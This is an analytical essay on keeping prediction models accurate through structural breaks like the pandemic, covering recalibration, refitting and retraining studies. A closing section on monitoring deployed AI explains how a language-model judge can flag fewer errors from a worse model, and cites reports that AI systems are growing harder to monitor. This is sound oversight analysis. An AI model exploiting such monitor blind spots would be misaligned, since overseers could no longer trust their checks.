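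A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two groups of models forecast over different ranges. According to the study's methods, the models without pandemic data were trained on data up to December 2019, so they forecast 2023 and 2024 from three to five years ahead, while the others forecast at most two years ahead. Forecasts are usually less accurate at longer range, even without a pandemic.

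The study may also have tested the models on different periods. With 24 monthly forecasts, the share inside the intervals can't be exactly 95% or 81.25%, the unrounded figure for the last model. But 57 out of 60 is 95%, and there are 60 months from January 2020 to December 2024. If the study scored the 2007–2019 model on all 60, that model's error includes its failure to predict the pandemic. The study also reports a root mean squared error of 13.1 for the last model, which is smaller than its average absolute error. That is mathematically impossible.

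Pandemic data might still have helped, because crash-related referrals had been falling over the whole study period and their 2020–2022 level may have been closer to the 2023 level than the 2007 level was. An analyst should therefore check that the remaining data are a better guide before dropping crisis data. A fairer test would keep the pandemic months in one model, set them to missing in another, and give both the same first few months of 2023.

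Andonov, Ulm and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (2023). They trained XGBoost and a neural network to predict whether patients at a university hospital in Munich would die after surgery. The first versions used patients from June 2014 to March 2020, and the new versions added patients from the first wave, in April and May 2020. The table shows the AUROC of each.

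| Test patients | XGBoost, without first wave | XGBoost, with first wave | Neural network, without first wave | Neural network, with first wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the model's own period | 0.951 | 0.923 | 0.942 | 0.877 |
| June – September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.747 |
| October 2020 – May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
| June – October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.884 |

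The versions with first-wave data did worse in every period, especially in the summer of 2020. Andonov and colleagues conclude that retraining too early can make a model less accurate if the change turns out to be temporary. They suggest running the old and new versions side by side for a while.

Yet first-wave patients made up only 2% of the new training data, and just 22 of them died. The new versions also did worse on their own held-back patients, which crisis data can hardly explain, because about 98% of those patients had surgery before the pandemic. Much of the decline probably came from the refitting itself. The researchers tuned each version separately, and the number of inputs XGBoost used fell from 587 to 275.

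The poor result for summer 2020 also seems to rest on very few patients. At the chosen risk threshold, the new XGBoost version detected 46% of deaths, with a confidence interval from 19% to 75%. Those figures match 6 detected deaths out of 13, although 61 patients died in that period. The old version's figures are consistent with a total of 61 deaths. The two versions may therefore have been tested on different patients, so the study is weak evidence that the crisis data caused the poor result.

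### Airbnb's model of a gradual break

Airbnb initially used dummy variables to model the pandemic's effect on lead times, the gaps between booking and travel. Katz reports that these variables fitted past data well but forecast badly. The pandemic was a series of shocks, including lockdowns, reopenings and new variants, and each changed lead times differently. A model with a dummy for every phase can match the average lead time in each. But it can't estimate the effect of a phase that hasn't started, and the earlier dummies don't show where lead times are heading.

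A single permanent dummy can at least continue into the future, but it assumes that the whole change happened at once. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, replaces that step with a gradual transition. The model adds this shift to its forecast for month t:

Δ × w_t × v

Here v is the direction of the change, meaning which lead times gain share and which lose it, and Δ is the size of the full change. The gate w_t is the proportion that has happened so far. If ℓ is the last month before the break, the gate is 0 up to ℓ and afterwards equals

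w_t = [S(κ(t − τ)) − S(κ(ℓ − τ))] / [1 − S(κ(ℓ − τ))]

where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The parameter τ controls when the transition happens and κ how fast. The model applies the shift to logarithms of ratios between the shares, which keeps every share positive and makes them add up to 100%.

Suppose guests book half of all nights less than a month ahead, and a break eventually triples the odds of a late booking, raising that share to 75%. With ℓ = 0, τ = 4 and κ = 1, the transition looks like this.

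| Months after the break | Gate | Share booked less than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.49 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 69% |
| 6 | 0.88 | 72% |
| 8 | 0.98 | 75% |

An analyst who fitted a permanent dummy after four months would estimate roughly the average shift so far, or 22% of the full change. The forecast for the fifth month would be 56%, when the true share is 69%. The dummy would summarise the past four months correctly but forecast too low because the change was still under way. Airbnb's models also adjust for recent errors, which would close part of the gap.

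Like the ramp in the Australian example, the gate has to be estimated from an unfinished transition. A small rise after two months could be the start of a large change or most of a small one. But the gate levels off at 1, so it can't produce unlimited growth. The model is also Bayesian, so its forecasts draw on many combinations of size, timing and speed that fit the data, and its intervals widen when those combinations lead to different forecasts. It still needs several months of data after the break before it is usable.

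Katz compared three versions on monthly lead times in four world regions, with forecasts starting in each month from July 2020 to January 2021. The error is the Aitchison distance, which compares the ratios between shares and is 0 for a perfect forecast. Coverage is the percentage of outcomes that fall inside the 80% prediction intervals, so it should be close to 80%.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Error: no break / dummy / gate | Coverage: no break / dummy / gate |
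|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month ahead | 28 | 1.209 / 0.932 / 0.921 | 53.6% / 66.1% / 79.6% |
| 3 months ahead | 20 | 1.196 / 0.910 / 0.947 | 39.0% / 57.5% / 75.0% |
| 6 months ahead | 8 | 1.067 / 0.664 / 0.768 | 43.8% / 56.3% / 75.0% |

One month ahead, the gate reduced the error by 24% compared with the model that ignored the break. (Airbnb's blog post also gives 31%, but the working paper's combined results support the lower figure.) The permanent dummy reduced it by 23% and was more accurate than the gate at longer horizons, when the transition was largely complete. The gate's main advantage was in its forecast intervals, whose coverage one month ahead was 80%, compared with 66% for the dummy and about 54% for the model that ignored the break. The test did not include a separate dummy for each phase, the approach the blog post criticises most.

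The gate can only rise, so it can't represent a crisis whose effects partly reverse. Katz tested this on the lengths of guests' stays in three regions. The share of stays of 28 nights or more rose sharply in mid-2020 and later fell part of the way back. In forecasts one month ahead, the dummy had an average error of 0.212 and the gate 0.247, and both had coverage slightly above 80%. In Latin America, where the reversal was most complete, the gate's error was 0.268, no better than that of the model with no break.

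Katz therefore recommends the gate when reliable intervals matter most and the change is likely to go in one direction, and the dummy when the change may reverse or the central forecast matters more. A second gate could represent the recovery, but different combinations of the two could fit the same data. If the recovery is slight or recent, a large shock that has partly faded is hard to distinguish from a smaller one that has lasted. The forecasts in both tests began no later than January 2021, so they don't show how well the model would have handled the end of the pandemic.

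## Recalibrating, refitting, rebuilding or leaving a model alone

How an organisation handles crisis data determines what a model can learn from. If a model is already in use, the organisation must also decide how much of it to change. The table lists the options from the smallest change to the largest.

| Response | What the analyst changes | Error it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing | None, but it adds no new errors |
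| Recalibrate the level | Moves all predictions up or down together | Predictions that are generally too high or too low |
| Recalibrate the level and spread | Also moves predictions closer together or further apart | Predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough |
| Refit | Re-estimates every parameter on newer data | Inputs that matter more or less than they used to |
| Respecify | Changes the features, assumptions or grouping | A relationship that the old structure can't represent |

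### Recalibrating an admission model

Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017), in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*, give the usual formula for recalibration:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here p is the old prediction, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. The analyst estimates a and b from recent patients whose outcomes are known. If the model is still well calibrated, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the old predictions are too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.8, for example, a prediction of 90% becomes 85%, and a prediction of 10% becomes 15%.

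The simplest version fixes b at 1 and changes only a. Suppose a hospital's admission rate falls from 30% to 20%. The difference between the two rates on the logit scale is

a = logit(0.20) − logit(0.30) = −1.39 + 0.85 = −0.54

This recalibration multiplies every patient's odds of admission by 0.58. A predicted 50% becomes 37%, 80% becomes 70%, and 10% becomes 6%. All the predictions fall but stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Recalibration therefore can't correct a decline in how well a model ranks patients.

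The −0.54 is exactly right only under label shift. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) defines this as a change in how common the outcome is, while the people with the outcome look the same as before and so do the people without it. In the hospital, there would be fewer admitted patients for every discharged one, but each group would have the same mix of ages and symptoms as before.

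Other changes can cause the same fall in the admission rate but need a different correction. Suppose the old model gave 20% of patients an 80% chance of admission, 40% of patients a 25% chance, and the remaining 40% a 10% chance, for an average of 30%.

| Why the rate fell to 20% | Old model's average prediction for the new patients | Correct value of a | A predicted 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
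| Label shift | 27% | −0.54 | 37% |
| Same patients, but everyone's odds of admission fell equally | 30% | −0.80 | 31% |
| Milder mix of patients, each with the same chance as before | 20% | 0 | 50% |

A hospital that knows its recent patients' outcomes can estimate *a* directly and get the right answer in all three cases. Tasche considers lenders, who may have an estimate of the overall default rate long before they know which borrowers will default. They have to assume a type of shift, because many different corrections would produce the same average. Once outcomes are known, lenders can partly check that assumption with the AUROC. Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a clear change rules out label shift, but a stable AUROC doesn't prove that label shift occurred.

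A model can also need recalibration when the outcome rate has barely changed. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* compared predicted and actual deaths among 1,618 patients in Barcelona over three COVID waves. About 20% died within 45 days in every wave, but the average predicted risk rose from 18.1% in the first wave to 23.5% in the third. Comparing the death rates in those two waves would suggest a shift of only −0.04, but the shift estimated from the third wave's outcomes was −0.32.

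### When a correct total hides a changed relationship

Recalibrating a model's overall level corrects its predicted total, even if the model is now wrong about particular patients. Suppose an emergency department sees 100 patients a day, 20 of them with chest pain. A new clinic then starts treating most of the chest pain patients without admitting them, and nothing changes for the other patients.

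| | Patients | Predicted admissions, old model | Predicted admissions, recalibrated | Actual admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 20 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 18 | 11 | 18 |
| **Total** | **100** | **30** | **20** | **20** |

The total is now correct, but the heart ward would prepare nine beds for two patients and the other wards would be seven beds short. The total is also correct only while the mix of patients stays the same. On a day with 40 chest pain patients and the usual 80 others, the recalibrated model would predict 29 admissions, but 22 would occur.

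An analyst who checked chest pain patients separately would find the problem at once. Estimating b would also reveal it, because the best value in this example is about −0.6, which would reverse the model's ranking of the two groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guideline for medical researchers, notes that simple corrections work poorly when the effects of individual inputs have changed, and that researchers may then have to re-estimate those effects.

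### Why a larger update can do worse

Refitting can correct such changes, but it needs enough recent data. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on American patients from 2007 to 2009, 17.8% of whom died, and tracked its performance on patients from 2010 to 2015, 13.2% of whom died. The table compares quarterly updates that used only the latest quarter's patients with those that used patients from the latest eight quarters. A lower Brier score is better.

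| Update | Parameters estimated | AUROC, one quarter of data | AUROC, eight quarters | Brier score, one quarter | Brier score, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate the level | 1 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Recalibrate the level and spread | 2 | 0.601 | 0.607 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.602 | 0.118 | 0.113 |

(Recalibration changes the AUROC slightly here because the figure pools patients from quarters with different corrections.)

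Refitting on one quarter's data made the model worse at ranking patients and no better by Brier score than leaving it alone. Each quarter had about 60 deaths, or four per parameter. With eight quarters of data, refitting performed as well as recalibration but no better. The simulation's conditions favored every kind of update, because each one was tested on the next quarter's patients, whereas a real hospital would have had to wait a year to learn who had survived.

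Ma, Jia and Zhang similarly found, in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, that correcting the overall level was more reliable than refitting when most of the error was in that level and recent outcomes were scarce. They recommend the simplest update that addresses the observed problem. Northwell's COVID survival model fits this advice, since a single shift removed most of its error.

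Even recalibration can do harm if it uses data from too short a period. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, recalibrated models that predict clicks on online advertisements, using ten days of records from October 2014. Recalibrating on the preceding six hours made calibration worse in about a third of cases, although each six-hour period contained at least 620,000 views. One model's predictions were 0.7 percentage points too low in the six hours before 29 October but 0.3 points too high on the day itself, so the correction raised predictions that were already too high.

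Using 12 hours of data cut the harmful cases from 13–17 of 36 to 3–5, depending on the training run. A 5% sample spread over the same 12 hours kept 88% of the improvement, so covering different times of day mattered more than the number of views. Using 24 hours increased the harmful cases again, so a longer period isn't always better. A hospital that recalibrated on data from one busy weekend would run a similar risk.

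Leaving a model alone is sometimes better than updating it. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated patients whose event rate stayed constant. The updated models were less well calibrated than the original, because there was no real change to correct for and each update added random error.

### How often a children's hospital should retrain

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested ten retraining schedules at Perth Children's Hospital. Their model combined several machine learning methods and used triage details, including the nurses' written notes. The data covered 409,307 visits from July 2018 to June 2024. They used the first year only for training and validation, then simulated the schedules over the next five years, which included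 the pandemic.

| Retraining | AUROC | Average bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Without retraining, the model's average bed error rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in the first half of 2024, when the hospital admitted about 38 children a day and the model predicted too few admissions. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.852 to 0.799, so recalibration alone could not have fully restored its performance. With weekly retraining, the average bed error fell from 2.47 to 1.78 between the same two periods.

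Williams and colleagues describe fortnightly and monthly retraining as not inferior to weekly retraining because the differences in bed error were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than a non-inferiority test, which would set the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the real loss was smaller. Still, the observed difference in error between weekly and monthly retraining was only 0.16 beds, which few hospitals would notice.

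The bed errors look too small. The paper defines them as averages of absolute daily errors. But with 187 visits a day and a Brier score of 0.113 for the weekly model, chance alone should produce an average daily error of about 3.7 beds, if patients' outcomes are independent. The published figures are more consistent with averaging each week's errors before taking absolute values, which lets high and low days partly cancel. The schedules can still be compared with one another, but the paper's favourable comparison with the error of 4.0 admissions that King and colleagues reported in London probably involves different measures.

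Retraining frequency seems to have mattered more here than in the other Perth study, where quarterly retraining was no better than half-yearly, possibly because the children's model used a rolling window while the other kept all its old data. Retraining took about five minutes on the hospital's computers, so computing time is little reason to retrain less often. Checking and approving a new version every week would take much more work. The study did not test recalibrating often and retraining occasionally, which might have given much of the benefit with fewer new models to approve.

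### Refit, respecify or hold at Airbnb

Most forecasting teams refit on a fixed schedule, so they rarely consider whether refitting is the right response. Katz describes how Airbnb's team now decides:

1. If the miss is within the range the model treats as normal, hold.
2. If the misses are in one direction and getting worse, respecify.
3. Otherwise, refit.

Leaving a model alone usually means waiting for the next scheduled refit. An unexpected forecast error tempts a team to refit early, so the newest data in an early refit tend to be the data the team understands least. Respecifying can mean adding something to the model or removing an assumption that is no longer true. Katz thinks teams neglect removal because it feels like giving something up.

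The team doesn't always need a new model for a real shock. When a sharp currency movement in a major market threw a forecast off for a couple of months, the team was first inclined to build a new model. It instead widened the existing model's priors, the ranges of parameter values assumed to be plausible, and that model worked well enough until the shock passed. By Katz's definition this was a respecification, but it was small and easy to reverse.

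The second rule can miss structural faults such as the outdated cancellation assumption. If the error stayed the same size every quarter, the rule would lead to a refit. A one-sided error that remains after a refit on data from the new regime is a more reliable sign of a structural problem.

### Which markets should inform each other

Katz's main example of respecification is Airbnb's model for markets with too little data of their own. Before 2020, the model pulled its estimates for these markets towards those of similar destinations with longer histories. During the recovery, markets that used to move together recovered at different rates. If one market had returned to 90% of its normal bookings and another to 30%, pulling both estimates towards 60% would make both forecasts worse.

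The team first refitted the model, but its estimates swung from quarter to quarter, and its error over the recovery period was about three times the pre-pandemic level. The team then changed which markets shared information in the model, linking them by geography and by how each was recovering. On held-out data, this cut the error by a little over half compared with refitting.

Katz's *When history fails you, borrow from geography* explains how the new links worked. Markets reopened at different times, so those that recovered early could supply starting estimates for similar markets that reopened later. Suppose early markets suggest that bookings will return to 40% of normal, with a standard error of 10 points, and the first local data suggest 60%, with a standard error of 20. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error gives 44%. If further local data still suggest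 60% but cut the standard error to 5 points, the same calculation gives 56%. The model therefore relies less on other markets as a market's own data accumulate.

This is the company's own account, and Katz gives no exact dates, error measure or number of markets. Cutting an error of three times the baseline by 55% would leave it 35% above the baseline, while Katz says it came within a couple of percentage points of the baseline. Both can be true if the baseline error was around 5 or 6%.

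Katz also says that the team's current rules would have ruled out refitting. But the team learned only by refitting that it made the forecast unstable, which was part of the evidence for a structural fault. A team in that position could refit a copy of the model and examine the results without using them for planning.

### A rule for when respecifying is worth the cost

Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, expresses the decision as a comparison of costs. A team should respecify when

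q × K × c_B > c_R

- q is the probability that the model's structure is wrong enough to affect decisions.
- K is the number of future periods in which the fault would cause losses.
- c_B is the average loss per period that the replacement would avoid if the structure is wrong.
- c_R is the full cost of respecifying, including staff time, testing, approval and any disruption to users.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 40% chance that its admission model has a structural fault. The fault would waste £5,000 a month on unneeded staff, and replacing the model would cost £20,000. Over 12 months, the expected saving from replacing it is 0.4 × 12 × £5,000 = £24,000, which exceeds the cost, so the hospital should replace the model. If it plans to retire the model in six months, the expected saving is only £12,000, so it should keep the current model until then.

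K matters particularly at the end of a crisis. If the hospital expects the unusual conditions to pass within three months, the saving falls to £6,000 even though the monthly loss is the same. q, K and c_B are hard to estimate just after a break, so the hospital should check whether other plausible values would change the decision. In this example, with K at 12, it should respecify if q is above one-third.

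A companion paper, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), applies similar reasoning to refitting. It compares the model in use with a copy that keeps learning, and recommends a refit when the expected loss from waiting exceeds the cost of refitting. In an illustration with Airbnb data, a change to payment policy on 26 January 2024 altered how far ahead guests booked. The rule called for a refit on 8 March, 16 weeks before the next scheduled one. It had also called for one in June 2023, when there was no visible shock. Airbnb has not released the data.

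### The test on 47,982 series

Katz tested how often to respecify a model, which means choosing its form again, such as whether it has a trend or a seasonal pattern. The test used 47,982 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, and each forecast came from an exponential smoothing model fitted to the latest 36 months of data. All the policies refitted the parameters every month but differed in how often they respecified the model. These are the results for forecasts up to three months ahead, relative to respecifying every month.

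| When the form is reconsidered | Error | Computing time | Searches per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1.0000 | 1.000 | 36 |
| Every 4 months | 1.0000 | 0.282 | 9 |
| Every 8 months | 1.0006 | 0.167 | 5 |
| Every 12 months | 1.0022 | 0.114 | 3 |
| When another form does much better, or after 8 months | 1.0022 | 0.283 | 5.1 |
| Never | 1.0087 | 0.060 | 1 |

Searching every eight months gave 93% of the benefit of searching every month and took a sixth of the computing time. Katz showed that every fixed schedule from two to 12 months was equivalent to monthly searching, within a margin of half a percent set in advance. Tracking signals did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches.

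A more cautious trigger used the same evidence to decide when to search for a new model form, but chose the form by a standard statistical criterion. It beat the eight-month schedule at every forecast length, though by less than 0.2% for forecasts up to 18 months ahead. A team would need a strong reason to build and maintain a complicated trigger for so small a gain.

These results provide little evidence about structural breaks. The competition took place in 2018, so none of its series includes the pandemic, and averaging over nearly 48,000 series would hide a large benefit in a few series that did have breaks. Katz therefore ran simulations with known changes.

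| Simulated change | Most accurate policy | Error relative to searching every month |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent shift in level, 30% or 80% | Search every month | 1.000 |
| Six-month burst of 60% | Never search | 0.936 |
| Isolated extreme values, 3% of months | Search only when triggered | 0.893 |

A permanent shift and a temporary burst required opposite responses but could look the same for the first month or two. After the 30% shift, the trigger did worse than the eight-month schedule because it delayed updating the model until evidence had built up, when an immediate change was needed. None of the simulated series had a shock that lasted two years and then partly reversed, as the pandemic's effects often did.

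The test also covered only a narrow kind of respecification, in which software picks from a list of at most 12 model forms. The software could not remove an outdated cancellation assumption or change which markets' data inform forecasts for other markets. Katz treats adding new structures to the list as a separate decision that people usually have to make, and recommends doing so for faults that recur and are costly.

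### Before and after any update

The medical reporting guideline advises researchers to measure a model's performance on new data before updating it. After the update, they need to compare the old and new versions' forecasts for the same recent period, which must be left out of the new version's training data. Ma and colleagues recommend setting aside a current sample for this comparison. It should cover calibration as well as ranking, and include results for important groups of patients, since a recalibrated model can be accurate in total but still make large errors within those groups.

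Comparing a new model with the old one can take longer than a hospital expects. Suppose the new model's daily absolute error is one bed smaller on average, but the daily difference between the two models' errors has a standard deviation of four beds. After 30 days, the average difference has a standard error of 0.73 beds, so the apparent gain could easily be chance. A one-bed gain would take about 64 days to reach twice its standard error.

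The hospital can keep the old version running in the background during that time and agree beforehand how large an error would make it switch back. Switching back requires the old parameters, code and input feeds, so the hospital can't do it if any of them were deleted on launch day. Under Katz's procedure, the team also records each decision, the evidence for it and its cost, including decisions to leave the model unchanged. The team can later use these records to check whether its thresholds were sensible.

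Crisis assumptions need a review date from the day someone adds them. Removing them, Katz says, "rarely has a deadline. Nobody schedules it." A useful entry in the model's records would give the assumption, the reason for it, the person responsible and the evidence that would justify removing it. For a cancellation assumption, the reviewer could re-estimate the cancellation rate each quarter and compare forecasts made with the old and new rates. Some reviews should follow known events, such as the end of free rapid tests in England, rather than fixed dates.

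## Monitoring AI systems through structural breaks

Organisations now run many AI systems in conditions that can change as abruptly as those in hospitals did in 2020. These systems include predictive models, such as those that score patients or borrowers, language models that produce text and code, and agents that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision.

In the table, "supported" means researchers have tested a lesson on that kind of system. "By analogy" means the same mechanism should operate there, but the evidence comes from other kinds of system. "Untested" means there is little reason to expect either success or failure.

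| Lesson from the pandemic | Predictive AI | Language models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| A model can rank cases well while its probabilities are wrong | Supported (Perth, Northwell) | By analogy |
| A change in inputs doesn't show that a model has got worse | Supported (Perth, Toronto) | By analogy |
| A small correction can work as well as a full refit | Supported where recent outcomes are scarce | Untested, and most users can't refit the model |
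| Alarm limits set in one regime may not suit the next | By analogy, from volume forecasts | By analogy |
| Temporary assumptions need a review date | By analogy, from Airbnb's account | Untested |
| Monitoring can detect that a regime has ended | Untested | Untested |

### What the rules for deployed AI require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. Providers must check that each system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and risk management, and correct it if it doesn't. They must also report serious incidents.

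It is less clear when these duties start. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as employment and border management, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that EU safety law already covers.

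The delay may not apply to monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of legislation, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the product group's monitoring and incident-reporting duties. If that is right, providers must already monitor compliance with requirements that won't apply for another two years, and it is unclear what that involves. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, isn't due until 2 September 2027, according to a compliance briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

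The original dates, since postponed, assumed that the standards would be ready in time, and that assumption failed. The Commission proposed starting the duties a set period after it had confirmed that standards and compliance tools were available, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but they again assume that the standards will be ready in time.

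In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can include a predetermined change control plan in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan could, for example, allow the manufacturer to recalibrate a hospital score whenever predicted and actual rates differ by more than a stated amount.

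Such plans suit foreseeable changes. A plan written in 2019 might have covered refitting a model on newer data, but it is unlikely to have covered a new disease for which hospital records had no code. The plan also permits changes without requiring the maker to detect when one is needed. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including how to detect drift, but the request created no new requirements.

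*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problem, drawing on three workshops held by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and their review of 87 papers. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but had no agreed way to set them. They also asked whether to re-evaluate systems on a schedule or after particular events, a choice forecasters also face when updating their models. The document lists such gaps but sets no requirements.

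| | What it requires when conditions change | What it requires for an outdated assumption |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider keeps checking performance and corrects a system that no longer complies | The provider documents key assumptions and keeps the documents current, but needs no review date for each |
| FDA change control plan | The maker may make the changes in the plan, while other significant changes need a new review | Nothing, unless the plan provides for removing it |
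| NIST survey | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the three directly requires anyone to retire an assumption that is no longer true. The AI Act comes closest, because a provider has to document its main design assumptions and would have to act if one of them made the system too inaccurate to comply. But Airbnb's cancellation assumption persisted even though the team regularly refitted its model, and a provider could likewise keep its documents up to date without checking whether each assumption still held.

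Many of the models in the pandemic studies would probably fall outside these rules. The AI Act counts emergency triage as a high-risk use, but a model used only to plan beds doesn't determine who is treated first. US law excludes software for hospital administration from its definition of a medical device. Forecasts of bookings or warehouse demand are even less likely to be covered by either law. Reviewing old assumptions is good practice for most of these systems, but the law probably doesn't require it.

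### When the world changes and when the model changes

A structural break can occur with a language model either because the world changes after its training data end or because its provider replaces it with another model while the users' work stays the same.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tested language models on questions generated from daily news and found that they answered less accurately as the events moved further beyond their training data. Giving the models recent news articles helped but did not remove the decline. However, a model may remember the answer to a question about an event before its training cut-off, whereas it has to predict a later one, so some of the decline reflects the change from recall to prediction. The result also doesn't show how much worse a model would become at work that depends little on current events, such as correcting grammar.

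The effect of changing a model is easier to isolate, because a tester can put the same questions to both versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The first version of the study used only primes and reported a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%. A later version used an equal mix of prime and composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. A model that switched to answering "not prime" every time would score zero on the primes-only test but 50% on the balanced one. The primes-only test therefore made a change in how the model tended to answer look like an almost total loss of ability.

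A company that buys access to a model can't refit it after a structural break. It can keep using the old version until the provider withdraws it, or it can change its own instructions, filters and thresholds. Outdated assumptions are likely to build up in these additions. Suppose a company tells its assistant never to calculate refunds because an early model often got them wrong. A later model might calculate them reliably, but the company's error reports wouldn't show that the rule had become unnecessary, because the assistant would never attempt the calculation. The company would have to test the new model without the rule.

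Users also adapt to a new model, which one workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called "interpretive drift". Suppose an old model fails on 5% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a new model fails on 4% and 30%. If users raise the share of hard tasks from 10% to 40% because the new model is better, the overall failure rate rises from 9.5% to 14.4%. This is covariate drift, and an operator who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

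### Why outcomes are harder to label

A hospital can soon check a prediction that a patient will be admitted, but a contract summary has no comparable outcome to check it against. Two lawyers may disagree about whether the summary is adequate, and a missing clause may matter only years later. Dolin and colleagues, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe labels for deployed systems as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Language models can also give different answers to the same request, so a single check is little evidence of how often a model fails.

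Many organisations therefore use another language model as a judge. If e is the true share of wrong answers, s the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and f the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake, the share of all answers flagged is

s × e + f × (1 − e)

The operator sees only this total. The figures below are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10% | 15% |
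| Wrong answers that the judge flags | 90% | 60% |
| Correct answers that the judge flags | 5% | 5% |
| **All answers flagged** | **13.5%** | **13.3%** |

The new model makes 50% more mistakes, but they are harder to spot, so the flagged share falls slightly. For the judge, this change in the kind of mistakes is concept drift. A monitor validated on one generation of models therefore needs to be revalidated on the next. Revalidation is especially important because several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

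People can check a random sample of answers by hand, but this is slow. For a true difference between rates of 10% and 15% to equal twice its standard error, they would need to check about 350 answers each from the old model and the new one. At ten minutes an answer, each change of model would require nearly 120 hours of checking. The operator of an admission model gets a similar number of outcomes from two or three days of ordinary hospital records.

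Agents add a further difficulty because small changes in accuracy compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 67% of 20-step tasks if any error ruins the task. At 97%, it completes 54%. Someone checking individual steps might dismiss a drop of one percentage point as noise. Checking whole tasks would reveal the problem sooner, but someone has to decide what counts as completing each task.

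### A broken trend in AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress face structural breaks too. One measure of progress is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss on N tokens of text that it has not seen is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

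In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

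Suppose a laboratory had planned to have a safeguard ready by the time loss fell a certain amount below its February 2026 level. The table shows how long the laboratory would have under each of the two trends.

| Fall in loss | At the old rate | At the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 years | 4 months |
| 0.10 | 4.5 years | 8 months |
| 0.20 | 9.1 years | 15 months |

A plan that expected a fall of 0.10 in the second half of 2030 would have needed its safeguard by October 2026. Refitting a single line to all the data would barely help. If the measurements were spaced evenly from November 2022 to November 2026, the line would fall by about 0.034 a year, less than a quarter of the new rate, because most of the measurements predate the break. Visits in Perth had the same effect on retrained admission models.

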